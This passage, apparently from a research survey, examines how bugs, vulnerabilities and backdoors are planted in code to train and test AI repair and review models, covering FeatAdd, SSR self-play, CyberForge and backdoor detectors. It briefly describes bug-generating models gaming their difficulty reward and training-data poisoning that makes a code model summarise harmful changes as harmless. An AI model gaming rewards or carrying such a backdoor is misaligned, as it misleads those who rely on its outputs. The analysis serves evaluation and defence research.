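The main argument for FeatAdd is that its bugs arise much as developers' bugs often do, by accident while adding a feature. Sonwane and colleagues also report that FeatAdd's mix of bug types is close to the mix in human edits, and that its bugs are better training material.

For the training comparison, Sonwane and colleagues first trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. The trained model solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. They then trained copies of it, each on about 1,200 further repairs from one collection. FeatAdd raised the score to 51.9%, R2E-Gym to 50.7% and SWE-smith to 50.5%, while BugInstruct made no difference. In the abstract of a later version, they report that FeatAdd's advantage over training on SWE-smith and R2E-Gym bugs is more than 4%.

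This is weak evidence of realism. The gap of two percentage points between FeatAdd and BugInstruct is about ten tasks out of 500. R2E-Gym also did worse than FeatAdd, although its bugs come from changes that people wrote. If training value measured realism, R2E-Gym should have come out ahead. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a smaller model, which solved 9.2% of the benchmark after training on mirrored pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions, 8.6% after rule-based edits and 5.7% after modified functions. Accidental faults (from rewritten functions) again beat requested ones (from modified functions), but the rule-based edits, which change the syntax tree blindly and are not natural, did almost as well as the accidental faults.

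FeatAdd guarantees only that the agent was not told to write a fault. The result may not resemble a developer's mistake, or be a mistake at all. Of the nine FeatAdd bugs that Sonwane and colleagues print, at least two look like sound features that conflict with an outdated test. In Faker, a library that generates fake data, the agent added a new category of data, and a test failed because it compares the available categories with a fixed list. In Pygments, which colours program text, the test's failure message congratulates the developer on improving the colour contrast and says to run a script that updates the stored values. In both cases, a developer would normally keep the code and update the test.

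These examples illustrate bug types, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. But an evaluation of code review would count each one as a seeded fault, and would mark a reviewer who rightly approved the feature as having missed a fault.

The procedure also differs from ordinary development. The FeatAdd prompt requires a complex edit with related changes in at least two files, so much of the spread across files comes from the instructions. According to the caption of the paper's BugPilot diagram, if the tests pass, the researchers ask the model to keep changing the code until the tests fail. If they did this for FeatAdd too, some of its faults are only loosely accidental.

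Yang and colleagues point out that well-maintained projects do not typically merge changes that break existing tests. Most real faults in such projects must therefore have passed the tests that existed at the time. FeatAdd, like BugInstruct and SWE-smith, instead keeps only faults that make existing tests fail.

Patch size also makes the repair rates hard to interpret. An agent repairing a FeatAdd bug faces hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code, so the lower rates may be due to the amount of code rather than to the bugs being accidental. A fairer comparison would hold the surrounding change constant. An evaluator could have a model build a feature, confirm that every test passes, and then have the model deliberately plant a fault in it. If these faults were as hard to repair as accidental ones in features of similar size, the accidental origin of FeatAdd bugs would not explain their difficulty.

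Some evidence suggests that deliberate faults need not look artificial. *BuggyMLE* (2026) describes a set of bugs injected into machine-learning code. A domain expert judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs to be plausible in production code (95% Wilson interval of about 74% to 97%), though one expert's judgment of plausibility is a fairly low standard. The bugs that a model rated most realistic were also the hardest to repair.

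Deliberate faults are also more practical for evaluation, because the generator can record what it broke and where. *WitnessGym* (2026) uses this to make its oracle stricter. Its agent must make a given command fail because of a specified type of bug, and unrelated failures do not count. An accidental fault has no intended failure to compare against, and someone has to find it in the new feature before scoring a reviewer's report.

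### Whether stronger models will keep making mistakes

FeatAdd depends on the generator making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues concede that the method may become less effective for training if a strong model no longer introduces bugs while adding features. They suggest generating the bugs with the weaker model that is being trained.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are writing fewer accidental faults, though the decline is uneven. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a framework for numerical computing, the share of patches that broke at least one existing test fell from 27.1% for Claude 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude 4.7. Across three successive versions of OpenAI's Codex, the share rose from 28.1% to 36.7% and then fell to 23.6%, even though each version solved more tasks than the last. In *SWE-CI* (2026), which follows agents through repeated rounds of maintenance, most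 models broke at least one passing test more than three quarters of the time. Only two Claude Opus models did so less than half the time.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows where such mistakes now tend to occur by giving agents a chain of requests on the same code, each in a new conversation. For every model tested, the most common type of first failure was a regression, in which the agent carries out the request but breaks something that already worked. Of the 1,251 regressions that broke a test meant to protect existing behaviour, 1,111 broke a feature the agent had built earlier in the chain and were caught by a test it had never seen. Only 126 broke the original repository's tests and nothing else.

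Accidental faults are therefore still available, but an agent that can run the project's tests before submitting will catch many of the failures that FeatAdd relies on. An evaluator could withhold some tests from the agent, or ask for several features in succession and keep the tests for the earlier ones. When Wei and colleagues' model fails to repair a planted bug, they use the resulting code as a new, "higher-order" bug, which they say resembles the way developers introduce faults unintentionally. This provides new faults as long as some repairs fail, though the code may still contain part of the planted bug.

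Better models may also make the labels less accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of 1,000 new features contain a real regression and another 20 merely conflict with an outdated test. About 9% of the resulting "faults" are then mislabelled. If a stronger model causes only 40 real regressions, the 20 conflicts remain, because a sound feature can still contradict an old test, and the mislabelled share rises to a third. The share would rise whenever real regressions become rarer but conflicts with outdated tests do not.

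### Planting faults in real pull requests

Code reviewers usually examine a proposed change, so a realistic test needs a change that contains the fault. FeatAdd has a model write that change. Qodo, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, uses changes that people wrote and has a model add the faults. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* is a vendor's account of its own test, but it describes the method in some detail.

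Qodo collected 100 merged pull requests from eight open-source repositories in seven languages. Each changed at least three files and between 50 and 15,000 lines, and none was reverted or needed an immediate fix after merging. A model first added breaches of each project's coding rules without changing what the code does. The next step added one to three functional bugs to each pull request, such as logic errors, mishandled edge cases and resources that the program never releases. Qodo checked every altered pull request twice and also listed any defects it noticed that were already there, for a total of 580 issues.

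Unlike SWE-smith and BugPilot, which require a test to fail, Qodo describes relying on people to check its faults. Its benchmark can therefore include faults that the project's tests would miss, but each label depends on someone's judgement.

The 100 pull requests contain 580 issues but at most three functional bugs each, so at least 280 of the issues must be rule breaches or native defects. A reviewer could find every functional bug and still have a detection rate of no more than 52%. The average of nearly six issues per pull request is also unusually high, and a reviewer who has already found two has good reason to keep looking.

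A comment counts as a find only if it correctly describes the issue and points to the file and line where the issue originates. A language model decides whether a comment meets this standard. The rule excludes vague warnings, but it would also reject a comment that correctly described the postage fault but pointed to postage.py. Any comment that matches nothing on the list counts as a false alarm, even if it describes a real defect that Qodo overlooked.

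Qodo reports that its own product came first, with an F1 score of 60.1%. F1 combines the detection rate *R* with precision *P*, the share of comments that match a listed issue:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A reviewer with 60% precision and a 60% detection rate scores 60%, and so does one with 80% precision and a 48% detection rate. The score therefore does not show how many faults a reviewer missed. Qodo also chose the repositories, the mix of issues and the scoring rules, so its first place is weak evidence that its product is better.

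Qodo acknowledges some of this in a later page, *AI code review benchmarks*, where it accepts that injected issues may not match the defects developers naturally write. The same page describes an alternative from Greptile, another vendor, which traced 50 bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. Those faults are real, but each pull request has only one known fault, and the published catch rate doesn't account for false alarms.

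GitLab's *Eval Dataset Analysis* gives an outside view, although GitLab also has a code-review product. It recommends borrowing the injection method but lists two relevant weaknesses. Most of the injected defects lie within a single file, even though every pull request changes at least three files. Because a language model wrote the defects, they may have patterns that other language models systematically detect or miss.

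## Training a model to write faults

A prompted model relies on what it has already learned about bugs and tends to repeat itself, as Yang and colleagues' model did with simple assignment mistakes. Training can change this. Researchers either train a model to imitate many real mistakes or reward it for planting faults that meet certain conditions.

### Replacing one token

Early work planted very small faults. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) changes one token in a function using a masked language model, which predicts a hidden piece of text from its surroundings. The program hides the token, and the model assigns a probability to each possible replacement. The program then excludes the original token and draws one of the others in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the hidden token is "<", and the model gives 70% to "<", 18% to "<=", 9% to "!=" and 3% to ">". With "<" excluded,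 the program picks "<=" 60% of the time, "!=" 30% and ">" 10%, whereas a uniformly random choice would pick each of the three equally often.

Richter and Wehrheim trained a fault generator together with a detector, so the faults became more plausible as the detector improved. Each fault replaces one token, and the detector reads only the function that contains it, so the method does not test cross-file faults.

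Their results were an early warning that a detector can do well on the kind of fault it learned from and much worse on real bugs. A simple detector trained on random operator swaps classified 89% of examples correctly when tested on more random swaps, 67% on swaps made by stricter rules, and 54% on real bugs, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on learned replacements helped but left a large gap. A stronger detector trained on them and then on rule-made faults located 92% of artificial operator faults and 48% of real ones. The same type of detector trained only on rule-made faults located 36% of the real ones.

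### Reversing corrections

Every bug fix contains a faulty version of some code and a corrected one. Reversing the fix gives a training example with the correct code as input and the faulty code as output, an idea that goes back at least to *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes* (2018). Recent systems use supervised fine-tuning to train language models on these reversed pairs.

*Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) took its pairs from programming exercises. Each pair is two similar submissions by the same person to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected for a wrong answer. After filtering, 10,310 pairs remained.

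The researchers first tried prompting, which often produced obvious bugs. They point to similar problems in DebugBench, an earlier collection written by GPT-4, where some bugs are marked by comments and 832 of 1,414 Python programs do not parse. When they fine-tuned a model to write out the whole faulty program, it often returned the program unchanged, so they trained it to write only the patch, or diff, which worked better.

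The MegaBugFix test set was built by sampling ten diffs for each of 3,438 correct programs. Filtering removed duplicates, programs that did not parse, programs that still passed every test, and programs that differed too much from the original. About 37% of the samples survived, leaving 12,629 faulty Python programs. The programs are standalone and average 13 lines, so none contains a cross-file fault.

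Szalontai and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, and all did worse on MegaBugFix than on older repair tests. The researchers suggest that training the generator on human mistakes made the faults harder to repair, but the older tests also use different programs. They stopped training when the generator began to leave more programs intact, so they selected it for breaking code reliably, not for realism. MegaBugFix also has nearly four variants of each correct program on average, so its results carry less information than 12,629 independent faults would.

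*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a generator on fixes from real repositories. The researchers kept 13,407 of more than 134,000 recorded fixes, drawn from 688 repositories, and excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified. The generator, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, reads one complete source file, chooses a fault and its location, and writes the diff. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the model describes the change in words and a separate program makes it. Both versions keep a fault only if it makes a passing test fail.

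The generator reads and edits only one file, so it cannot coordinate changes across files. It can still produce a fault like the postage error, and training may even encourage such faults. Chen and colleagues reverse each fix one file at a time, so if a fix updated both parcel.py and postage.py, undoing only the change to parcel.py would leave the two files inconsistent. They do not report how many of their faults depend on another file.

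They also prompted the same Qwen3.5-9B, without fine-tuning, to modify or rewrite code in the same files, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the model. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four models repaired.

| Repairing model | Prompted to modify | Prompted to rewrite | SWE-at-Scale | SWE-at-Scale+ | Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
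| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.8 | 70.9 | 48.5 | 33.2 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 40.2 | 38.5 | 31.7 | 16.8 | 69.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.6 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 64.9 | 72.8 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 97.0 |

Training made the faults harder to repair for all four models. But the prompted faults were already harder than the real ones, so training moved the set further from real bugs on this measure. Some of the gap may not be due to how subtle the faults are. The real bugs have been public since 2024, so the repairing models may have seen their fixes. A language model wrote the bug reports for the planted faults, and a report that leaves out something the tests require makes the task harder.

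Three software engineers found the trained faults believable. They compared planted faults with real ones from the same code and judged which they would be more likely to meet at work. They favoured SWE-at-Scale's faults 55.9% of the time and SWE-at-Scale+'s 61.2% of the time. If the planted faults were indistinguishable from real ones, the engineers would favour them about 50% of the time, so these figures suggest that the faults look typical, but they don't establish that such faults are common.

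Training also reduced repetition. When Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 50 files, 88% of SWE-at-Scale's usable patches were distinct, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash prompted to modify the code. Training on 2,000 examples from 100 repositories gave a wider range of bug types than training on 2,000 examples from five repositories.

### One model that plants and repairs

SSR, Wei and colleagues' self-play method, needs no collection of past mistakes. It trains one model as both planter and repairer through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The planter receives a repository with its dependencies installed and has to work out for itself how to run the tests. It then submits five things:

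- a patch that plants the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens some of the tests that would catch it
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the relevant test files, so that the system can restore the originals before scoring a repair
- a program that converts the test output into a pass or fail for each test

The system runs these to confirm that the bug is reproducible and applies the check that restores one file at a time. The repairer then gets the faulty code with the weakened tests, and it sees the missing tests as its description of the problem.

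The second patch is useful for evaluation because most real faults in well-maintained projects get past the existing tests. An evaluator could give a reviewer the faulty code with the weakened tests and keep the original tests as the oracle. SSR allows some tests to keep failing after the weakening, so the evaluator would have to require that all tests pass. The evaluator should also delete the repository's history, as SSR does, so that nobody can look up the original code.

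Wei and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model to plant a bug. A plain request worked worst, because the model made superficial one-line edits such as changing a variable's starting value from 0 to 1. All three prompts set a minimum number of files to change, which evidently did not prevent trivial edits. Telling the model to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable gave better training results. The best results came from choosing at random between removal and a second strategy, in which the model searches the project's history for fixes or improvements and undoes some of them.

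The historical strategy resembles SWE-at-Scale's, but the model reverses fixes in the project's own history instead of learning from other projects. It can also undo related changes in several files at once, which SWE-at-Scale cannot. Removing code is less suitable for testing code review, since a missing block can be conspicuous and few real bugs arise that way.

### Which bugs the reward favours

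In SSR, the planter's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed, usually out of eight:

- −1 if the bug fails validation
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

The reward is 1 − 1.8/8 = 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it repairs four times. The reward is negative if the model repairs the bug five or more times.

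Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. If the model's true chance of repairing a bug is *p*, the average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8(*p* + (1 − *p*)⁸).

This works because 1 − 1.8*s* already equals −0.8 when *s* is 1. The reward departs from the straight line only at *s* = 0, where it is 1.8 lower, and this happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. The average reward is highest when *p* is about 0.26, close to the figure of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give. It turns negative when *p* falls below about 0.09, so a bug that the model would repair one time in twenty earns −0.28 on average, even though it is repairable.

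Bugs that the model can never repair include some of its own blind spots, and the reward discourages the planter from producing them. A test set from this generator could therefore underrepresent the faults that the same model, acting as a detector, is most likely to miss. Wei and colleagues do not discuss this effect. It is an inference from the model's failures at repair, and noticing a fault in a review is a different task.

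Rewarding difficulty may also have only a weak effect. Wei and colleagues tried a simpler reward that gave 1 to any valid bug and −1 to any invalid one, and the model trained with it did almost as well. They suggest that the planter can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. However, the scores measure how well the model repairs bugs, so they don't show whether it planted similar bugs under the two rewards.

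Other reward designs can favour bugs that a model consistently fails to fix. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a "student" model with help from a stronger "teacher". In a pilot study, the student failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 planted bugs. SSR's rule would penalise all 47, but the teacher repaired 17 of them at least once. *SWE-growth* therefore rewards the model that plants the bugs when the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, or when the student sometimes succeeds but less often than the teacher.

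An evaluator could likewise use a second model to check whether a fault is repairable before discarding it as impossible. The other 30 bugs in the pilot may be broken tasks or may be too hard for both models. The student and teacher are both Qwen models, so they may also share some blind spots.

### Bugs built from failed repairs

SSR's other source of faults is failed repairs. The code they leave behind contains what SSR calls higher-order bugs, which the model then tries to repair from a fresh start. Wei and colleagues added these partly because removing code has a narrow effect, since the repairer mostly has to rebuild what is missing. They stop after one round because later rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

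Suppose the planter deletes the code in postage.py that works out the price. The repairer's version rounds the weight down to a whole number of kilograms. A 3 kg parcel still costs £6, but a 3.6 kg parcel costs £6 instead of £7.20. If a test covers the second parcel, the repair fails and the rewritten code becomes a higher-order bug. It looks much more like a programmer's mistake than the original deletion did.

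The label is less precise, though, because the whole calculation differs from the original file but only the rounding is wrong. An evaluator would have to find the faulty line before scoring a reviewer, as with the accidental faults in FeatAdd.

Higher-order bugs may also counteract the reward's tendency to steer the model away from its blind spots. Each one contains code that the model meant to be correct, so these bugs probably overrepresent the mistakes it tends to make. A test set built from them could be unusually hard for that model and easier for others. SSR's ablations remove or replace one component at a time, but none isolates these bugs, so their contribution to SSR's results is unknown.

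### Why better repair does not make a fair test

Training with SSR raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. It also outperformed training on issues and tests that people had written or selected. Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at repair, and training it only to repair bugs from earlier self-play runs helped less than training it to do both.

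These gains are well above the noise of about two points that Wei and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified, but they may not carry over to other settings. When Liang and colleagues reimplemented the method with a different model and 101 starting issues, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores varied between their evaluation runs.

A generator can earn SSR's kind of reward without producing realistic faults, so even a large gain does not show that the planted bugs are a fair stand-in for real ones. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in short programs. Its generator was rewarded for bugs that made a test fail and were neither trivial nor impossible to repair. During training, the generator drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs, and the repair model got better at fixing bugs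 written by language models but worse at fixing bugs written by people.

Choi and colleagues addressed this by anchoring the generator to 900 reference bugs. The generator earned extra reward when its edits resembled the reference edits, and the repairer trained directly on some of the reference bugs. Compared with ordinary self-play, this raised the average repair rate by 7.0 percentage points, including 3.4 points on bugs with human involvement. The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. They also measured success by repair, so the result is only indirect evidence that the generator's bugs became more realistic.

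A generator can also earn a high reward with a narrow set of bugs. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" generator that relies on one type of bug and adjusts how well it is hidden until the solve rate reaches the rewarded level. Another version combines several moderately hard bugs, so that a repair counts only if it fixes them all. They present these as theoretical possibilities and recommend keeping the generator close to its original instructions and to a wide range of real code.

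Choosing bugs by solve rate can also bias comparisons between models. If a planter produces bugs that its own model repairs a quarter of the time, that model will score about 25% on the set regardless of how hard it finds real bugs. Another model with the same overall ability could score higher, because the bugs weren't selected to be difficult for it. An evaluator who uses a trained generator should therefore base the mix of difficulty on real faults and not select bugs by solve rate.

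## Planting vulnerabilities and backdoors

Most of the generators described so far keep a fault only if it makes a test fail. That rule works badly for security because a project's tests mostly cover ordinary use, while attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never send.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. A weakness is a flaw of a kind that can undermine security, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, gives each kind a number. A weakness is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it in the program as a whole. Whether they can often depends on code in other files. For example, a function that never checks the length of its input does no harm if every function that calls it has already made the check.

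*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-level backdoor as hidden access that opens when a user supplies a specific input, such as a password written into the program. The online shop's program would have a backdoor if one line gave free postage to any customer who entered the voucher code TEST100, which is not on any list of vouchers.

Many papers on "code backdoors" study backdoors in the language model itself, rather than in the code under review. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data. The trained model then gives an output of the attacker's choice whenever a certain trigger appears in its input, and otherwise behaves normally. Such a model might, for instance, summarise a harmful code change as harmless. The success rates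 in these studies measure whether an attacker can corrupt a model, not how well a reviewer finds planted code.

### What code reveals about intent

A developer may have added TEST100 to try out the checkout page and forgotten to remove it, or may have wanted free postage, but the line of code is the same either way. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a GitHub security report, warns that a good backdoor can be indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake, so investigators need other evidence to establish intent. Kokkonis and colleagues allow for unintentional backdoors, such as debugging access that a developer forgot about.

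An evaluator knows why a planted backdoor is there, but a detector may have only the code. Suppose the evaluator tells one model to make a careless mistake and another to write a backdoor, and both produce the TEST100 line. If the scorer gave credit only for the correct word, "mistake" or "backdoor", the same report on the same code would be marked right in one case and wrong in the other.

A benchmark should label what the code does and keep its origin separate. The label should give the changed lines, the type of weakness, an input that triggers it and what an attacker gains from that input. The evaluator can also record the generator's instructions, but these should affect the score only if the detector receives evidence about intent, such as the history of the change and who proposed it.

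Where an attacker adds a backdoor also limits what a test can represent. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) sorts known attacks on open-source software by route. In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held the code of the programming language PHP and added malicious changes. In 2010 and 2011, attackers altered the packages that users downloaded for two file-transfer servers, vsFTPd and ProFTPD, but not the repositories. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, took effect only when the library was used by OpenSSH, a remote-login program that depends on it. A test in which reviewers read one repository resembles the PHP attack. It cannot represent the altered packages, and it could represent the XZ attack only if reviewers also received the OpenSSH code.

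### Why the tests have to pass

CyberForge, Lbath and colleagues' system for planting weaknesses in C and C++ projects, reverses the usual rule that a planted bug must break a test. Call the original program *v* and the altered one *v*′. CyberForge accepts a weakness if

- every test passes on *v*′, and
- a proof of vulnerability, an input or script that demonstrates the weakness, triggers it on *v*′ and not on *v*.

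No change can satisfy both this rule and the usual one if the tests are the same. Running the proof on the original program rules out weaknesses that were already there and scripts that always report success.

One of CyberForge's cases is in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. An image file contains segments, each of which begins with a field giving its length. The altered program lacks the original's check that the file contains that much data. The lengths in ordinary images are correct, so every test passes. But if a malformed image has a segment length greater than the data it contains, the altered program reads past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory. Lbath and colleagues compare the bug to Heartbleed, a well-known vulnerability disclosed in 2014 that followed the same basic pattern.

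Passing the existing tests is a weak condition, partly because test suites can be small. Guetzli has ten tests, and many ordinary bugs would also get past a suite of that size. The median project that CyberForge considered has 41. Even when the tests miss a fault, someone reading the code might notice it at once.

A backdoor needs a further check, to confirm that only someone who knows a secret can use it. Suppose the altered shop accepts every voucher code. If the tests try only real vouchers, they all pass, and an order with an invented code gets free postage only on the altered version. This change would satisfy CyberForge's rule, but it isn't a backdoor, because any invented code works. An evaluator can test for this by trying many other invented codes, which a shop with a real backdoor should reject. A finite number of trials can't prove that only one code works, but it would quickly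 expose a shop that accepts them all.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as triggering the planted flaw. Many security tests wait for a crash, or use a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program misuses memory. Kokkonis and colleagues point out in *ROSA* that a well-written backdoor neither crashes the program nor misuses memory. Their detector instead compares the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it receives similar inputs. Two wrong passwords should both lead to an error message, so if one of them starts a new process, the program has treated it differently. For a planted backdoor, the evaluator knows the intended effect and can write a more direct check, such as whether the parcel costs nothing.

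### How few attempts survive

CyberForge uses projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. To qualify, each project had to build and run its tests unattended, pass all of them, and give identical results five times in a row. One hundred projects qualified. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, planted the weaknesses through two pipelines.

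The fuzzer-guided pipeline chooses functions that the project's existing fuzzing setup can reach, and the model weakens one security check there. The model then writes a proof, and a fuzzer also searches for an input that triggers the vulnerability.

The agentic pipeline can plant weaknesses elsewhere. It picks places that resemble functions with known vulnerabilities, or has agents explore the code and propose places. After the model makes its change, the remaining steps are:

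1. Build the project and run its tests, and return any failure to the model.
2. Trace how data moves through the program, to see whether input from outside can reach the altered code.
3. Write a proof of vulnerability and run it on both versions.
4. Confirm that the error has the expected type and occurs in the expected place.
5. If this fails, write another proof, and after several failures plant a new weakness.

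Together, the pipelines produced 1,034 validated cases from 16,172 attempts, a yield of 6.4%. The cases cover 80 projects and 63 weakness categories. Lbath and colleagues also tested the agentic pipeline with parts removed. In the table, a plausible injection is a change that builds and passes the tests.

| Version of the agentic pipeline | Plausible injections | Validated |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 68.2% | 0.0% |
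| With data tracing only | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| With retries only | 77.6% | 3.5% |
| Full workflow | 77.6% | 7.5% |

The full workflow raised the share of plausible injections by only nine points, so most of the improvement came from finding ways to trigger the weaknesses. The 77.6% may not describe the main run, because Lbath and colleagues also report that the agentic pipeline lost 58.8% of its candidates at injection, which would leave at most 41.2%. They probably counted candidates differently for the two figures.

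A failed attempt may still have introduced a real weakness. The most common cause of failure in both pipelines was a proof that never triggered anything, either because the weakness wasn't there or because the model couldn't work out how to reach it. If an evaluator had skipped validation and labelled every plausible injection from the full workflow as a vulnerability, the proofs would support only about 10% of the labels (7.5 / 77.6), and anywhere from zero to about 90% of the labels could be wrong.

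This filter also removes weaknesses that are real but hard to trigger, so the surviving cases probably lean towards those that are easier to reach. In 421 of the fuzzer-guided pipeline's 643 cases, the released proof replays an input that the fuzzer found, and the fuzzer ran for only 90 seconds on each candidate. A detector that can run a fuzzer might find many of these cases quickly, while one that cannot run the program would have to work them out from the code. An evaluator using such cases should therefore report whether the detector could execute the program.

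Validation is still fairly cheap. Generating the set cost $253 in electricity, or an estimated $433 if the researchers had paid a hosting company to run the model. At the hosted price, each case would cost 42 cents, compared with 0.7 to 11 cents for each ordinary bug in SWE-smith.

### Labels without a working trigger

Many collections of vulnerable code contain no proofs. *AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from an overlapping team that plants weaknesses in single C and C++ functions. A series of agents analyses the function, makes the change, compares the result with the original, runs a simple code checker and repairs failed attempts.

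The team checked small, self-contained programs with a formal verifier, which searches for a possible execution that breaks a safety rule. On one collection of these programs, a single model succeeded 31% of the time and the full workflow 85%. Further training raised this to 91%. The verifier could not handle functions cut out of real projects, because the definitions those functions rely on were missing, so three researchers inspected 100 of them by hand. They could not decide on 3 of the functions and found the intended kind of flaw in 90 of the other 97 (93%).

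Reviewers saw a weakness in 90 of the 97 finished AVIATOR functions they checked (93%). The 95% Wilson interval is about 86% to 96%, so probably between 4% and 14% of such labels are wrong. That is much better than the worst case for CyberForge's untested injections, but the two percentages measure different things, because CyberForge's 7.5% is the share of attempts for which the system produced a working trigger. Lbath and colleagues say they assessed weaknesses, not vulnerabilities, because confirming a vulnerability would mean showing that someone could exploit it. Nobody can tell from a single function whether its callers already make the missing check.

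Wrong labels can do more than lower every score. If a fraction *a* of the labels is correct, and a detector flags a share *r* of the real faults and a share *f* of the harmless changes labelled as faults, its measured detection rate is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Of two hypothetical detectors, the first finds 80% of real faults and flags 10% of harmless changes, while the second finds 70% of real faults and flags 60% of harmless changes. The table applies the formula to label accuracies that Lbath and colleagues collected for AVIATOR and other sources. BigVul and DiverseVul contain real code, which their makers labelled automatically from past security fixes. The other three sources are generators.

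| Source of faults | Correct labels | Careful detector's score | Nervous detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 52.0% | 66.0% |
| VulScribeR | 82% | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| VGX | 90% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| AVIATOR | 93% | 75.1% | 69.3% |

When more than a sixth of the labels are wrong, the nervous detector scores higher even though it is worse in both respects. The label accuracies come from separate audits with different standards, so small differences between them may not be meaningful. But the low figures for BigVul and DiverseVul show that taking code from real projects doesn't guarantee correct labels. An evaluator who has no proofs should at least audit a random sample of cases and publish the error rate.

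Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report no such audit in *Beyond Single Bugs*. They took 1,000 source files in each of four programming languages from GitHub and had a model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite each file with one, three, five or nine weaknesses. This gives roughly 16,000 altered files, although they give the figure as 40,000 in their abstract. They describe no step for compiling or running the altered files, and the labels are the weaknesses the model was told to add. Qwen2.5-32B is also one of the five detectors tested.

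Their main finding is that detectors miss a larger share of weaknesses when a file contains more of them. On C files, the detection rate of Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, fell from 94.4% with one weakness to 46.4% with nine. Pushkar and colleagues attribute such declines to models stopping after they find a few problems. But the generator may also have planted fewer weaknesses than requested. If it planted only 49% of those requested in the nine-weakness files, and Llama still found 94.4% of those present, the measured rate would also be about 46%. A working trigger for each weakness would settle which explanation is right. Neither explains why Llama's rate on Python files rose from 51.1% with one weakness to 59.4% with nine.

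The published results have other problems. Almost every precision figure is 1.0 or very close to it, so the detectors almost never named a weakness that was not on the list. That is surprising because the files came from GitHub and nobody had checked them, and Pushkar and colleagues warn that correct reports of faults already in the code would count as false alarms. The results for the detector Mistral-Small-3.2 are also identical for C and Python to the last decimal place, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

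### Tests that contain planted backdoors

Most of the vulnerabilities CyberForge plants are memory errors. Only about ten of its 1,034 cases concern permissions or access control, the categories closest to a backdoor. Test sets made specifically from backdoors are much smaller than CyberForge.

Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSARUM, a collection of seven authentic and ten synthetic backdoors, for *ROSA*. Their detector found all 17, in an hour and a half on average. An older tool, Stringer, found four and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

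Lily, the later system in *Not In My Git Yard*, compares two versions of a program and raises an alarm only if an input causes behaviour that is absent from the old version and unusual for the new one. Kokkonis and colleagues tested it on 13 changes that added a backdoor and 432 safe ones, and on 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases, with ten minutes of fuzzing per trial. It detected 90% of the backdoored changes and 83% of the backdoored releases, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 4.3%. These are good results, but the pool of backdoors was small. Because Lily runs the program, the results also do not show how hard the same backdoors are to notice by reading the code.

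Safe controls are particularly important here because real backdoors are rare. Suppose one code change in 100,000 contains a backdoor. Lily would catch it 90% of the time, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.2% it would also flag about 200 safe changes, so only about one alarm in 220 would be genuine. A test containing only backdoored programs would not reveal these false alarms.

BinaryAudit tests AI agents on compiled programs, which lack the source code and most of its names. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors by hand into open-source network software such as web servers. In most tasks, an agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor, using tools that translate machine code into something more readable. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 49% of the detection tasks. On clean programs, models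 reported non-existent problems 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001% for practical use. If one program in 100,000 had a backdoor, a 0.001% rate would mean about one false alarm for each real backdoor.

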